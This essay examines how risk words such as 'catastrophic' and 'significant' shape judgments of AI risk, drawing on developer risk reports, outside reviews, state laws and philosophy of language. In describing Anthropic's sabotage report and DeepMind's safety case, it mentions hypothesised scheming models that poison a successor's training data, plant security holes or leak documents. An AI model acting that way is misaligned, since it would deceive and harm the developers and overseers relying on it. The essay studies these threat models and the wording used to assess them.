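# How words such as "catastrophic" and "significant" affect judgments about AI risk

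## The parts of a sentence about risk

AI developers, legislators and safety researchers describe the dangers of AI mostly in words. A company calls the risk from its newest model "very low". A California law imposes duties related to "catastrophic" risk. An outside reviewer finds a gap in a company's evidence and judges that the gap does not lead to "significant" risk. Often nobody states what would count as very low, catastrophic or significant, so readers use their own standards, and two readers can agree with the same sentence but believe different things about the risk.

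Much of this language comes from three kinds of document. A system card is published with a model and reports the developer's tests and safety findings. A risk report is the developer's periodic assessment of the risk from its models and safeguards together. A safety framework is the developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Readers of these documents include outside experts whom developers ask for a review, officials, since the documents can serve some regulatory requirements, and commentators such as thezvi, whose *Anthropic Risk Report* covers the AI company Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026.

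### Risk as likelihood and severity

In everyday speech, "risk" vaguely means that something bad may happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives five technical meanings. The word can mean the unwanted event itself (lung cancer is a risk of smoking), the cause of the event (smoking is a health risk), or the event's probability (the risk that smoking shortens a smoker's life is about 50%). It can also mean the event's expectation value, which is its probability multiplied by a measure of its severity. Fifth, it can mean that someone makes a decision with known probabilities.

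In many technical disciplines, the standard meaning of "risk" is now an expectation value, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This meaning entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. If severity is measured in deaths, a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 500 people and a 1-in-10 chance of one that kills five are equal risks, because each comes to half an expected death. The European Union's AI Act, as printed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk more loosely as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, without specifying that the two should be multiplied.

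The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites linguistic evidence that these technical definitions have had virtually no impact on how people use the word "risk" in non-technical contexts. A company can therefore write "risk" to mean expected harm and a newspaper reader can take it to mean probability, without either noticing the difference.

### Four kinds of risk word

Since risk has two ingredients, some words describe one of them and some describe the whole.

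A severity word describes how bad an outcome would be. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses the severity word "catastrophic" and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. A likelihood word describes how probable an outcome is. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) calls the company's model Claude Opus 4 "unlikely" to have dangerous goals that stay stable across conversations.

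Degree words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" mean that an amount is large enough to matter. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Such help is usually called uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with other available means. Search engines and textbooks already provide some help, so whether a system meets the threshold depends on how much help counts as significant.

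A risk rating is a single label that covers both the likelihood and the severity of a risk. The summary table in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists four ratings. The rating is "very low but not negligible" for both sabotage by AI models and the production of already known chemical or biological weapons, "very low" for automated research, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel chemical or biological weapons. Each label covers a range. For example, Anthropic later rated the risk from its model Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's rating for misalignment then rose to "low" in August.

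One word can have more than one of these uses. "Significant" is a degree word when it describes a contribution or an improvement, but before "risk" it is close to a rating. The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, defined a "significant risk" as one that is significant because of the combination of its severity, intensity, probability and duration, among other things. The definition lists these factors but sets no threshold for how severe or probable a risk must be to count as significant.

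### One claim taken apart

On 28 October 2025 Anthropic released its pilot sabotage report together with an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) summarizes in one sentence Anthropic's conclusion that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and its close successor Opus 4.1 is "very low but not negligible", in the sense that the models pose no "significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes".

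The claim concerns danger from the model itself, when it acts on aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic examined nine pathways. In one, the model poisons the training data of its successor, and in another it plants security holes for later models to find. All nine create conditions in which a catastrophe becomes possible later, but none directly causes what the company calls "mass-casualty events or similarly bad outcomes".

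Anthropic uses three words of degree, each for a different part of that chain. The first "significant" describes how large the risk is that the model does such things at all. "Significantly" describes how much the model's action would contribute to the catastrophe. "Catastrophic" describes how severe the outcome would be.

These grades can differ for the same risk, as they do in one of the nine pathways. In that pathway, Opus 4 leaks Anthropic's internal documents onto the open internet, which would take little skill. Anthropic considered this pathway the least well mitigated of the nine and the most likely to lead to "a significant incident", but expected it to contribute much less to catastrophe than the more direct pathways. A leak would do harm by weakening Anthropic's competitive position, which would count as a catastrophic risk only on the company's assumption that its work makes AI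 safer on balance. Anthropic had no confident ranking of the nine pathways by expected harm, which combines likelihood and severity.

METR's sentence first rates the risk as "very low" and "not negligible", then uses "in the sense that" to explain the rating as "no significant risk". That explains only "very low", because a model with no risk at all would also pose no significant risk. For both parts of the rating to be true, the risk must be too large to neglect and too small to be significant. In ordinary English that range is narrow, if it exists at all, because "insignificant" and "negligible" are near-synonyms. Perhaps METR means that Anthropic should keep working on the risk but need not stop using the model. That is a sensible thing to tell people, though it is closer to a recommendation than to a measurement.

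METR uses "significant" differently again when it grades its own objections. A "minor" issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, a "significant" issue introduces "meaningful uncertainty" about some claim without affecting that conclusion, and a "critical" issue is likely to affect it. This defines the term, but with another degree word, "meaningful." "Significant" has nearly the opposite force in Anthropic's claim. A single significant risk would have made that claim false, but METR listed three significant issues and still agreed with the report.

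The ratings also vary. In its executive summary, METR agrees that catastrophic sabotage risk from the two models is "low". It later agrees that the risk from internal use of Opus 4 is "very low", and shortly after that gives the report's key conclusion as "sabotage risk is low". The middle statement might have a lower rating because its scope is narrower, but I think most readers would conclude that METR more likely attached no weight to the difference between "low" and "very low".

 

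### The same claim with numbers in it

The full claim is that there is a less than *t* probability that the model takes actions that raise, by at least *d*, the chance of an outcome at least as bad as *c*. "Significant" stands in for *t*, "significantly" for *d* and "catastrophic" for *c*. The table gives two possible values for each. These values are illustrative and don't come from Anthropic or METR.

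| Wording | Blank | Value for a strong claim | Value for a weak claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| no "significant" risk | *t*, probability of such actions | below 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 100 |
| contribute "significantly" | *d*, rise in the chance of the outcome | 1 percentage point or more | 50 percentage points or more |
| "catastrophic" outcomes | *c*, deaths | 1,000 or more | 10 million or more |

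With two possible values for each of its three parts, the sentence can make eight different claims. A model exactly at the three strong values would add 0.001 expected deaths (1/10,000 × 0.01 × 1,000). One at the three weak values would add 50,000, which is 50 million times as many. The words alone allow either reading. Readers reject the second because they think no company could decently call that risk very low.

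The table also shows that a denial of "catastrophic" risk rules out less when the writer reserves the word for worse outcomes. If it means at least ten million deaths, the denial doesn't cover a disaster that kills a hundred thousand. Likewise, a higher standard for contributing "significantly" leaves more of the model's possible behaviour outside the denial. In a warning, however, a higher standard makes the claim stronger.

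Some of the eight claims cannot be ranked. For example, a probability below 1 in 10,000 for the ten-million-death outcome and a probability below 1 in 100 for the thousand-death outcome are both reassuring, but neither implies the other.

The table leaves out two choices. The first is the time period. A probability of 1 in 1,000 per year comes to about 1 in 100 over ten years, and "later" has no end date. The second is how to measure a contribution. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic gave a proportional increase of 50% or more as an illustration of a "very large increase" in the likelihood of global catastrophe. A 50% increase adds half a percentage point if the chance of catastrophe was 1%, and five points if it was 10%. The company also calculated that a model that raises the likelihood of a catastrophe by half carries about half as much expected harm as the catastrophe risk it adds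 to. Anthropic was explaining a different phrase in a later document, so this doesn't settle what "contribute significantly" meant in 2025, but it shows that a company can attach a number to such a phrase.

Anthropic stayed with words in 2025 because it did not think anyone understood the pathways well enough for its team to agree on "a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". That is a fair reason to withhold an estimate but a weaker reason to leave the scale undefined, because people who disagree about whether a risk is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 20,000 can still agree that "very low" means anything under 1 in 1,000. In their announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) add that they chose the title "risk report" because they meant to set out the existing level of risk as they saw it, not to argue that they had reached any specific level fixed in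 advance.

### The same claim in other words

Anthropic's wording also varies. In their opening summary, Bowman and colleagues write of actions that "substantially contribute" to later catastrophic outcomes, and a few paragraphs below, of actions that "contribute significantly" to them. They evidently treat the two adverbs as interchangeable. In the full report, Anthropic also applies "very low but not negligible" to the models' contribution to catastrophic risk and to the risk of catastrophic outcomes that the model's actions "substantially enabled". Enabling is a much stronger condition than contributing, because it suggests that the catastrophe would not have happened otherwise.

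The severity word later changed. In February 2026 Anthropic described sabotage as raising the risk of "future catastrophic outcomes". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes a very similar description from the August 2026 report, with "future significantly harmful outcomes" instead. The new phrase sounds calmer but, taken literally, covers more, since an outcome can be significantly harmful without being close to catastrophic. The post also quotes the August report's definition of the quantity it assesses, an "expected total" of catastrophic harm. On that definition risk is an expectation value, so doubling the number of deaths at the same probability doubles the risk. The 2025 phrase "risk of autonomous actions" is most naturally read as a probability, which doesn't depend on the number of deaths.

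Rewording a claim about risk can change what it covers, how alarming it sounds, or both, and it is hard for readers to tell which the writer intended. This raises three questions about "catastrophic", "significant", "very low" and similar words. What do they describe that someone could check? What attitude do they convey beyond that description? Do people judge a risk differently when the word changes but the evidence stays the same?

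## Descriptive and expressive meaning in risk words

A word's descriptive meaning is the information it gives about the world, which helps determine whether a sentence containing it is true. Its expressive meaning is the attitude or feeling it conveys beyond that. Philosophers and linguists developed several tests for telling the two apart, mostly using insults, swear words and words for moral character. The tests can also be applied to "catastrophic".

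### Words that differ only in tone

In an 1897 manuscript, the German logician Gottlob Frege compared "This dog howled the whole night" with "This cur howled the whole night". He held that both sentences express the same thought, although "cur" conveys contempt for the animal. He called this kind of difference colouring. Sander (2019) explains in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring* that, on this view, the two sentences are logically equivalent and a speaker who uses "cur" doesn't assert that the dog is contemptible. A listener who is fond of the dog therefore can't call the sentence false on that ground. LibreTexts' *Expressive meaning* gives similar pairs, such as "horse" and "nag" or "alcohol" and "booze".

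The source of the contempt is less clear. In *Sense and Reference*, a translation of an 1892 essay, Frege (1948) compares understanding a name to looking at the moon through a telescope. The moon is what the name refers to. The image inside the telescope is the name's sense, which many people can share, and the image on each observer's retina is a private "conception". Frege grouped colouring with the private conceptions and called it "not objective". The philosopher Michael Dummett concluded that Frege saw colouring as subjective association, and most scholars followed him. Sander objects that the most subjective-sounding passages are about poetry, and that Frege elsewhere appealed to common usage. If the alarm in "catastrophic" comes from common usage rather than private association, the writer of a risk report can know how readers will take the word and can choose another.

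*The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms*, a 1937 paper by the American philosopher Stevenson, defines a word's emotive meaning as its tendency, acquired through the history of its use, to produce feelings in people. In Stevenson's example, a man refers to Miss Jones, who is 59, as an "old maid". He means no harm, but she thinks he is encouraging the others to despise her. "Elderly spinster" would have described her equally well and caused less offence. Stevenson distinguished emotive meaning from the speaker's purpose, which can change from one occasion to the next. Someone can say "I am loaded down with work" to give news, to drop a hint or to get sympathy. "Old maid" tends to offend whatever the speaker intends. By the same reasoning, an engineer can write "catastrophic" purely to describe a failure and still frighten people.

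Bertrand Russell gave the best-known example on BBC radio in 1948: "I am firm, you are obstinate, he is a pig-headed fool." The pattern is now called emotive conjugation because it runs through the grammatical persons like a verb. The three descriptions are meant to fit the same behaviour, but their factual meanings differ somewhat, since "obstinate" implies holding out against good reasons and "firm" does not. The pattern also works for risk-taking: "I took a calculated risk, you took a chance, he was reckless." "Reckless" also adds a factual claim, that he ignored the danger, but three witnesses could easily describe the same act in these three ways.

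Severity words don't conjugate like this. "My accident was serious, yours was severe, his was catastrophic" sounds like a report of three increasingly severe accidents. That is some reason to think these words differ mainly in what they describe.

### "Damn" and "catastrophic" compared

Swear words are the clearest case of expressive meaning. In *The expressive dimension*, Potts observes that words like "damn" affect a conversation immediately and powerfully, although speakers struggle to define them. "Catastrophic", by contrast, is easy to define, and means roughly "doing enormous damage".

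According to Sander, the philosopher David Kaplan claimed that "Kaplan was promoted" follows from "That damn Kaplan was promoted", but not the other way round. The word "damn" adds a dislike that the plain sentence doesn't express. Frege would have rejected this asymmetry, since in his theory colouring doesn't affect what follows from what.

Catastrophic damage is severe, but severe damage may not be catastrophic, so this inference also works in only one direction. The reason is different, because more facts about the damage could justify the step from "severe" to "catastrophic", while the step from "Kaplan" to "that damn Kaplan" requires disliking him, whatever the facts about the promotion.

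A standard test is to put the word in a negated sentence, in an "if" clause, or in a report of what someone else thinks.

| Sentence type | With "damn" | With "catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | The damn server failed. | The failure was catastrophic. |
| Negation | The damn server didn't fail. | The failure wasn't catastrophic. |
| "If" clause | If the damn server fails, call me. | If the failure is catastrophic, call me. |
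| Reported speech | Ana thinks the damn server failed. | Ana thinks the failure was catastrophic. |

With "damn", the speaker sounds annoyed in all four sentences, even the one in which the server works. With "catastrophic", the speaker calls a failure catastrophic only in the plain statement. In the negation the speaker rejects that judgement, in the "if" clause the speaker leaves it open, and in the report the speaker attributes it to Ana. "Expensive", "severe", "serious" and "significant" work the same way. Someone who says "if the harm is severe", "the harm isn't serious" or "Ana thinks the risk is significant" has not called anything severe, serious or significant. METR's summary of Anthropic's sabotage claim uses "catastrophic" in a denial, and nobody would think METR sounds alarmed there.

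Contradicting the speaker gives the same result. If someone answers "The damn server failed" with "That's not true", they deny that the server failed, but not that the speaker is annoyed. The same answer to "The failure was catastrophic" can mean that the failure was severe but not catastrophic.

Reported speech is the least reliable of these tests. In *Beyond Unpluggability*, Sauerland (2007) describes Potts's earlier view that a speaker who says "that damn bastard John" conveys a low opinion of John wherever the phrase stands in the sentence. Sauerland notes that Potts later accepted some exceptions. In Sander's example, "B believes that the cur was howling", the contempt can be B's or the speaker's. Negation and "if" clauses give clearer results, which are enough to show that "catastrophic" doesn't work like "damn".

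However, these tests only detect the speaker's attitude. Stevenson's emotive meaning is an effect on listeners, and negating the word may do little to prevent it. "We found no catastrophic risk" can leave a reader uneasy simply because it brings catastrophe to mind. A word's connotation is the feelings and associations it tends to evoke, so "catastrophic" can have a connotation without expressing the speaker's attitude. But the thought of a million deaths is upsetting however it is worded, so a feeling counts as connotation only if it differs between two words that readers take to describe the same thing.

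### Words that describe and evaluate at once

"Catastrophic" might also contain a value judgement in the way that "cruel" does. Calling someone cruel is a criticism, even though "cruel" isn't a swear word and "If he is cruel, leave him" doesn't accuse anyone of cruelty. Philosophers call such words thick terms, because they both evaluate a thing and describe it in some detail. Thin terms such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate a thing but describe it very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses the example of "selfish". A bad act is selfish only if the person put herself ahead of others to some degree.

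Philosophers disagree about how such words convey an evaluation. Some, including Bernard Williams and Hilary Putnam, hold that the evaluation can't be separated from the description. Others treat it as part of the word's meaning, as "unmarried" is part of the meaning of "bachelor". Pekka Väyrynen thinks that the evaluation is pragmatic, which means that listeners infer it from the fact that someone used the word. This kind of inference is called a conversational implicature. For example, listeners normally infer from "I ate some of the cookies" that the speaker left some, although the sentence would still be true if the speaker had eaten them all.

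Väyrynen's view seems plausible for severity words. If someone says that an accident killed ten thousand people, listeners can work out that the speaker thinks this is bad without relying on a rule of English. Perhaps they do the same when they hear "catastrophic".

A speaker can cancel a conversational implicature without contradiction. "I ate some of the cookies, but I'm not saying that I left any" is a little odd but consistent, whereas "Tom is a bachelor, but I'm not saying that he is unmarried" is contradictory. If Väyrynen is right about thick terms, a speaker should be able to call someone rude and then take back the criticism without contradiction.

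Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, tried this with 868 online participants. They first taught participants what "contradict" means and excluded the 89 who failed the training, leaving 779. Each participant saw only one kind of sentence, such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy", and rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). The sentences used six negative terms, such as "cruel" and "selfish", and six positive ones, such as "honest" and "generous". Some groups saw the terms applied to a person's character and others to the person's behaviour.

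| What the speaker took back | Mean contradiction rating |
|---|---|
| Part of a word's meaning (a couch is furniture) | 7.33 |
| Criticism in a negative term, behaviour | 7.29 |
| Criticism in a negative term, character | 7.21 |
| Praise in a positive term, character | 6.22 |
| Praise in a positive term, behaviour | 5.98 |
| Implicature in most contexts ("some" suggests "not all") | 3.04 |
| Implicature in a particular situation | 2.70 |

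If the evaluation were an ordinary conversational implicature, the thick terms should have scored around 3. The negative terms scored so close to the sentences about word meaning that the analysis found no reliable difference. The evaluation was easier to cancel for positive terms, and "honest" had the lowest score of all when it described behaviour, at 5.12. Willemsen and Reuter suggest that people can easily imagine someone being too honest but can hardly imagine cruelty for the right reasons. They also suggest that people are less willing to let a speaker take back an insult because an insult does more harm. That would raise the negative terms' scores for social reasons unrelated to their meaning.

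The experiment counts against Väyrynen's view for words like "cruel", but it doesn't show that the criticism is part of what makes a sentence true or false. Willemsen and Reuter point out that a convention could attach the evaluation to the word in some other way. For example, "The damn server failed, but I have nothing against it" is hard to accept, even though the speaker's annoyance has no bearing on whether the server failed. If an attitude can't be cancelled, it is attached to the word, but the negation test is needed to tell whether it is also part of the claim. Each word therefore needs both the cancellation test and the negation test. Willemsen and Reuter tested only ethical adjectives, so the evidence for risk words still consists of judgements about example sentences.

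### "Risk" as a thick term

The word "risk" may itself be thick, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, most of Hansson's (2004) definitions of the word refer to an "unwanted event". "There is a risk that the patient will recover" sounds odd because it implies that recovery is unwanted. Even if recovery and death are equally probable, normally only death is called a risk, because it is the unwelcome outcome.

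The philosopher Niklas Möller analyses risk and safety as thick concepts in his dissertation, *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009). He rejects the traditional account of a thick concept as a factual description plus an evaluation, and argues that the two "must be understood as a whole". A project summarized on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, reached the same conclusion about risk and safety. The summary contrasts this with a large camp in risk research that treats risk as an objective property of the world, to be studied like any other natural phenomenon.

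Suppose two factories each cause one expected death a year. In one, the danger is spread over a million residents, and in the other it falls entirely on ten night cleaners. Probability multiplied by severity is the same for both, yet many people would call the second factory's risk worse, without making an arithmetic mistake. A defender of the objective view can reasonably answer that the second factory is less fair but no riskier. But that answer doesn't help with deciding which events count as harm, for example whether AI causes harm if it raises average incomes but puts many people out of work.

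Even if Möller is right, "risk" isn't expressive in the way "damn" is, since "If there is a risk, tell me" can be a calm request. His argument implies that any risk estimate depends on an earlier choice about which outcomes are unwanted, so two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about the risk.

### Verdicts on four words

"Catastrophic" is mostly a descriptive word for damage at the top of a scale. A speaker who uses it can't consistently deny the damage, so "The failure was catastrophic, but I'm not saying that it did much damage" is a contradiction. The word doesn't commit the speaker to alarm, though. It is consistent to say "The tank failed catastrophically, and the engineers were delighted to have found its limit" or "The election was catastrophic for the government, and I'm delighted."

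A philosopher who thinks that the evaluation is part of the meaning can accept all of this, because she doesn't claim that "catastrophic" works like "damn". If badness is part of what the sentence asserts, "not" should remove it along with the rest of the assertion, and it does. She can also ask what the scale measures. A flood that drowns a city and a flood that refills a dry lake may move the same amount of water, but only the first is catastrophic. People explain the difference with words such as "damage", "harm" and "loss", which are evaluative too. The high contradiction ratings for "cruel" also fit her view.

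This argument shows that the descriptive meaning of "catastrophic" includes a judgement about what counts as harm. But "severe harm" requires the same judgement, since the flood that refills the lake does no severe harm either. A writer who replaces "severe" with "catastrophic" claims more harm, but both words share whatever evaluation is involved in calling it harm. Any further attitude that "catastrophic" conveys and "severe" does not must come from connotation or from what readers infer from the writer's choice of word.

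The amount of judgement in "catastrophic" also varies with the kind of harm. *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora* (Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, 2023) distinguishes thick and thin adjectives from descriptive ones like "narrow" and from "value-associated" ones like "sunny", which describes weather that most people happen to like. When "catastrophic" stands for a number of deaths, it is close to a value-associated adjective for something people dislike, because anyone can count deaths without first deciding whether they are bad. It is closer to a thick adjective like "cruel" in Anthropic's example of the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", where people have to judge which changes count as damage. Reuter and colleagues suggest that "truly" and "really" often bring out an adjective's evaluative side. "Truly catastrophic" is more natural than "truly narrow", but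 this is weak evidence of evaluation, since "truly" can also mean that a strong word is no exaggeration.

"Severe" is the most purely descriptive of the four. It sounds natural to say "The frost was severe, and the gardener was pleased because it killed the slugs." The word can sound calmer than "catastrophic" because of an implicature about size: "severe" suggests "not catastrophic", just as "some" suggests "not all". A speaker can cancel this implicature by saying "severe, indeed catastrophic". The reverse, "catastrophic, indeed severe", doesn't work because "severe" is lower on the scale.

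"Serious" describes size in "a serious injury", but in "a serious allegation" it means that people ought to pay attention, even if the allegation turns out to be false. In this second use, it sounds contradictory to say "It's serious, but I'm not saying that anyone should pay attention", and saying "It isn't serious" withdraws the demand for attention. That makes "serious" the closest of the four words to a thick term. In drug trials, medical researchers define "severe" by the intensity of a side effect and "serious" by outcomes such as death or a hospital stay, so a severe headache need not be a serious event.

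"Significant" can describe good things as well as bad, as in "a significant improvement". Whether an amount counts as significant depends on what the speaker wants to do about it. Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from what he called disagreement in interest. In his example, one person wants to go to the cinema and another to a concert. Learning which film star and which conductor are on that night may settle their disagreement, but they could also know all the facts and still want different things. Similarly, two reviewers can agree that a risk is 1 in 1,000 and disagree about whether it is significant, because one of them wants the company to act and the other doesn't. More tests of the model won't resolve that disagreement. Stevenson gave "I do like this; do so as well" as a rough paraphrase of "This is good", and "This risk is significant" often means something like "I'm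 going to act on this; do so as well". This recommendation depends on the writer's purpose, so a calm writer can make it as well as an alarmed one.

### The same definition for two words

The last test is to give two words the same definition and see whether any difference remains. Suppose a policy defines both "severe" and "catastrophic" as "causing at least 1,000 deaths". Under that policy, "The accident was severe" and "The accident was catastrophic" are true in the same cases. If readers accept the definition and still find one sentence more alarming, the difference can't be descriptive.

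A stipulated definition separates the two kinds of meaning because it immediately sets what a word stands for in a document, but not what readers will feel. On Stevenson's account, the feeling comes from the word's history of use, which one definition doesn't change. He also thought that no two words have quite the same emotive meaning, so a definition is bound to lose some of it. In statistics, researchers call a finding "significant" if it would be unlikely to arise by chance, however small the effect, but many readers still take the word to mean "important".

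People can exploit this gap. Stevenson used the term "persuasive definition" for a definition that gives a familiar word a new conceptual meaning "without substantially changing its emotive meaning" (quoted in Aberdein 1998, *Persuasive Definition*). ICAR's *Definition (4)* retells his example, in which two people discuss a friend. One says the friend lacks culture, pointing to gaps in his education and his literary references. The other replies that he has imagination, sensitivity and originality, and is therefore a man of far deeper culture than most. The second speaker keeps the praise in the word "culture" but applies it to different qualities.

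"Catastrophic" can be redefined more broadly or more narrowly. A campaigner could define it to include any loss above a million dollars and still provoke the alarm that people associate with mass deaths. A company could reserve it for human extinction and then reassure the public that its model poses no catastrophic risk. A definition is persuasive in Stevenson's sense only if it serves to redirect people's attitudes, although he allowed that the person using it may not be aware of this. An unusual threshold alone doesn't make a definition persuasive, since legislators, for example, have to draw a line somewhere.

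The test's one weakness is that readers may forget or ignore the definition and go on assuming that a catastrophic accident kills more people than a severe one. They would then be more alarmed by "catastrophic" because they imagine more deaths, which is a difference in descriptive meaning. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to ask readers how many deaths they think each word stands for. If two groups give the same number and one is still more alarmed, the cause is either the word's connotation or what the readers infer about why the writer chose it.

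## What "catastrophic" and "severe" mean in AI laws, company policies and research

Some writers on AI risk put a number on "catastrophic", but the numbers differ widely. California's AI law sets the threshold at 51 deaths or serious injuries. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity, set it at about 800 million deaths, or a tenth of everyone alive. Several AI companies write about preventing "catastrophic" or "severe" harm without giving a number.

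### How California defines "catastrophic risk"

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers developers of the largest AI models, those that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. As reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, it defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

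People tend to shorten this to "50 deaths", which leaves out the injured. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis for legislators, uses the short form in its summary. But an accident that seriously burns 51 people and kills nobody is also large enough to count.

Other conditions make the definition narrower than the number alone would. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

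Suppose a hospital chain uses a frontier model to set drug doses, and a fault in the model kills 5,000 patients. Almost everyone would call this a catastrophe, but on its plain wording, SB 53 doesn't seem to classify the risk of it as catastrophic, because it involves no weapon or escape from control, and an honest dosing error isn't murder. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people can get in much the same form from sources other than AI models. A fall in share prices, however large, doesn't count as property damage.

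So California's term picks out a size of disaster and a set of causes. The ordinary word only does the first.

### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, used the term "critical harm". Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but wanted a law based more firmly on evidence. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 followed their June 2025 report.

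The committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), covers a draft that set the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 100 people. By September the number had fallen to 50, but the $1 billion figure stayed the same.

Halving the number of victims required makes the definition wider, which is strange because the committee explains that the bill's supporters had narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. According to the committee's list of changes, they dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue at which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. The list also includes "narrowing and refining various definitions", but not the lower number of victims or a reason for it.

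Lowering the number from 100 to 50 made the law broader, but the rest of the definition became narrower, and in some cases that matters more. The July draft covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final law covers cyberattacks only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid and 5,000 people died, the July draft would have covered it, but the final law apparently wouldn't. The July draft also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", so connected smaller incidents could together have reached the threshold.

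New York changed both the term and the threshold in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 used "critical harm", which meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). It also barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December with amendments. In an updated comparison, Gluck describes the signed act's definition of "catastrophic risk" as identical to California's, and the ban on deployment no longer appears.

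Within six months, New York replaced "critical" with "catastrophic", which most people would consider a stronger word. But it also halved the number of victims needed and lightened the duties.

Even specialists can lose track of which threshold is higher. In the first comparison, Gluck calls California's threshold "higher" than New York's because it is 50 people rather than 100. Gluck may have meant "stricter for companies", but a threshold of 50 is lower in the ordinary sense because fewer victims are enough to reach it.

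### What AI companies mean

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses "severe harm" for the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That threshold is dozens of times higher than California's threshold for "catastrophic" in number of victims, and hundreds of times higher in financial loss. Readers who assume that "catastrophic" means something worse than "severe", as it usually does, will get the relative size of the harms backwards.

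Anthropic defines "catastrophic risk" without a numerical threshold. In its February 2026 risk report, it uses the term in its "plain meaning" and doesn't adopt any statutory definition. Anthropic says the term refers to the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, and repeats the examples from its safety framework: existential threats and the destabilization of global systems.

These two explanations differ, because in plain English people call a plane crash or a dam collapse catastrophic, though neither threatens humanity or any global system. Anthropic describes a specialist sense of the word that is common among people who work on AI safety. The report gives some idea of the scale when it discusses new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. There, Anthropic writes of damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19, which killed millions. These weapons are only one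 of its four categories of risk, so the comparison can't serve as a general threshold.

Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. This is legally sensible, and the company is open about it, but it means that Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in two senses. An attack that killed 60 people could count as a catastrophe in its filings to California without contradicting the statements about catastrophic risk in its risk report.

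Google DeepMind deliberately leaves open what counts as severe harm. In 2025 it published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to deploy. It concluded that the model lacks the ability to cause "severe harm" by secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by six outside reviewers, points out that the safety case doesn't define severe harm. Elsewhere DeepMind had described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and had said that deciding whether a harm is severe "is the purview of society".

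That is a reasonable view about who should decide which risks are acceptable, but a weaker reason for leaving the term undefined in a technical argument. DeepMind can let society decide what is severe and still state how large a disaster its own evidence rules out. The reviewers made much the same objection, writing that no one can review a safety case whose central property lacks a full definition. They therefore supplied their own definition, which covers a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

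One of their main criticisms depends on this. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops nearly all human employees from causing severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm. The reviewers responded with two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed bad code and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

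CrowdStrike's outage counts as severe by the reviewers' definition, but Knight Capital's loss doesn't, because it was less than half of their $1 billion threshold. The estimated losses in both cases are far too small to meet OpenAI's definition. CrowdStrike's outage therefore refutes DeepMind's premise if "severe" means a billion dollars in losses, but neither example refutes it if "severe" means thousands of deaths.

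AI companies' safety frameworks often lack measurable risk thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on the criteria for stating the most risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. The scores cover only what companies have published, so a company may use a number internally, but outsiders can't check it or notice if it changes.

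### Scales with several steps

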